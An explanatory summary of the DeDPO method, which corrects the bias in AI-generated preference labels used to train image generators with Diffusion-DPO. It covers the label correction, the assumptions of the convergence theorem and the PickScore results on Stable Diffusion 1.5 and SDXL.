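Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, address a bias in the labels and keep the Diffusion-DPO loss as it is. Human labels are expensive, so they let an AI model label most of the pairs, then correct for its systematic mistakes. Let ℓ(label) be the loss on a pair with a given label, N the total number of pairs and n the number with human labels. The DeDPO loss is

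average of ℓ(AI label) over all N pairs + average of [ℓ(human label) − ℓ(AI label)] over the n human-labelled pairs.

If the developer chooses the n pairs at random and the AI model has not trained on them, the two AI terms cancel on average. The expected loss is then the same as if humans had labeled every pair, however bad the AI labels are.

The loss is linear in the label, so the correction can be made by changing the labels. A pair with only an AI label g keeps it, while a pair with a human label z gets g + (N/n)(z − g). Suppose people prefer C to A 80% of the time, the AI model always prefers A, and people label a quarter of the pairs. If 1 means C is preferred and 0 means A is preferred, the pairs without human labels keep the label 0, and the others get 4 or 0, for an average of 3.2. The average over all pairs is 0.8, the correct preference probability. Pooling the human and AI labels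 without this correction would give 0.2 and reverse the ranking.

When a record's label is 4, the size of the loss gradient never falls below 3, however large the lead, so the loss on that record has no minimum. Similar pairs with other labels normally offset this, but a network flexible enough to fit each record separately could keep lowering the loss without limit.

The convergence theorem excludes this case through its assumptions:

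- the AI model learned from data independent of the preference training;
- the predicted leads stay within fixed limits;
- any estimate of each pair's chance of getting a human label is at least as accurate as the AI labels;
- the model family has limited complexity (a finite VC dimension).

The mean squared error in the predicted leads is then at most of order 1/N plus the fourth power of the AI model's error, so an AI error of 0.1 contributes only about 0.0001. The 1/N is somewhat misleading because the correction averages over only n human verdicts. Its random error shrinks with n, so the rate holds only if the human share stays fixed as the dataset grows. The theorem also defines error relative to the best model for the Diffusion-DPO loss, so all the approximations in that loss still apply.

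Pham and colleagues tested DeDPO on the image generators Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. They used 1,250 human-labelled pairs and 3,750 pairs labelled by Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that agreed with people about 80% of the time. The table gives PickScore, an automatic estimate of human preference, for two training datasets.

| Method and labels | SD 1.5, FiFA | SDXL, FiFA | SD 1.5, HPDv2 | SDXL, HPDv2 |
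|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| DPO, 1,250 human and 3,750 AI | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| DeDPO, 1,250 human and 3,750 AI | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |
| DPO, 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

On FiFA, DeDPO matched DPO trained on four times as many human labels. On HPDv2, the methods hardly differed, and quadrupling the human labels barely helped DPO. Adding AI labels did little. With about 1,200 human labels on Stable Diffusion 1.5, increasing the AI-labelled pairs from 3,000 to 98,000 changed DeDPO's score from 21.91 to 21.89.

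The debiasing may not explain all of the gain. Pham and colleagues also tried labels from CLIP, an older image–text model. These matched human labels only about half the time, so they should add almost nothing. On SDXL with FiFA, DeDPO with CLIP labels scored 22.57, the same as DPO with human labels alone, as the theory predicts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 it scored 21.90, nearly as high as with Qwen's much better labels. When they made synthetic labels by flipping a random 20% of the human ones, DeDPO scored only 21.72. Some of the improvement on Stable Diffusion 1.5 probably comes from a side effect on training, such as the larger gradients from the amplified labels.
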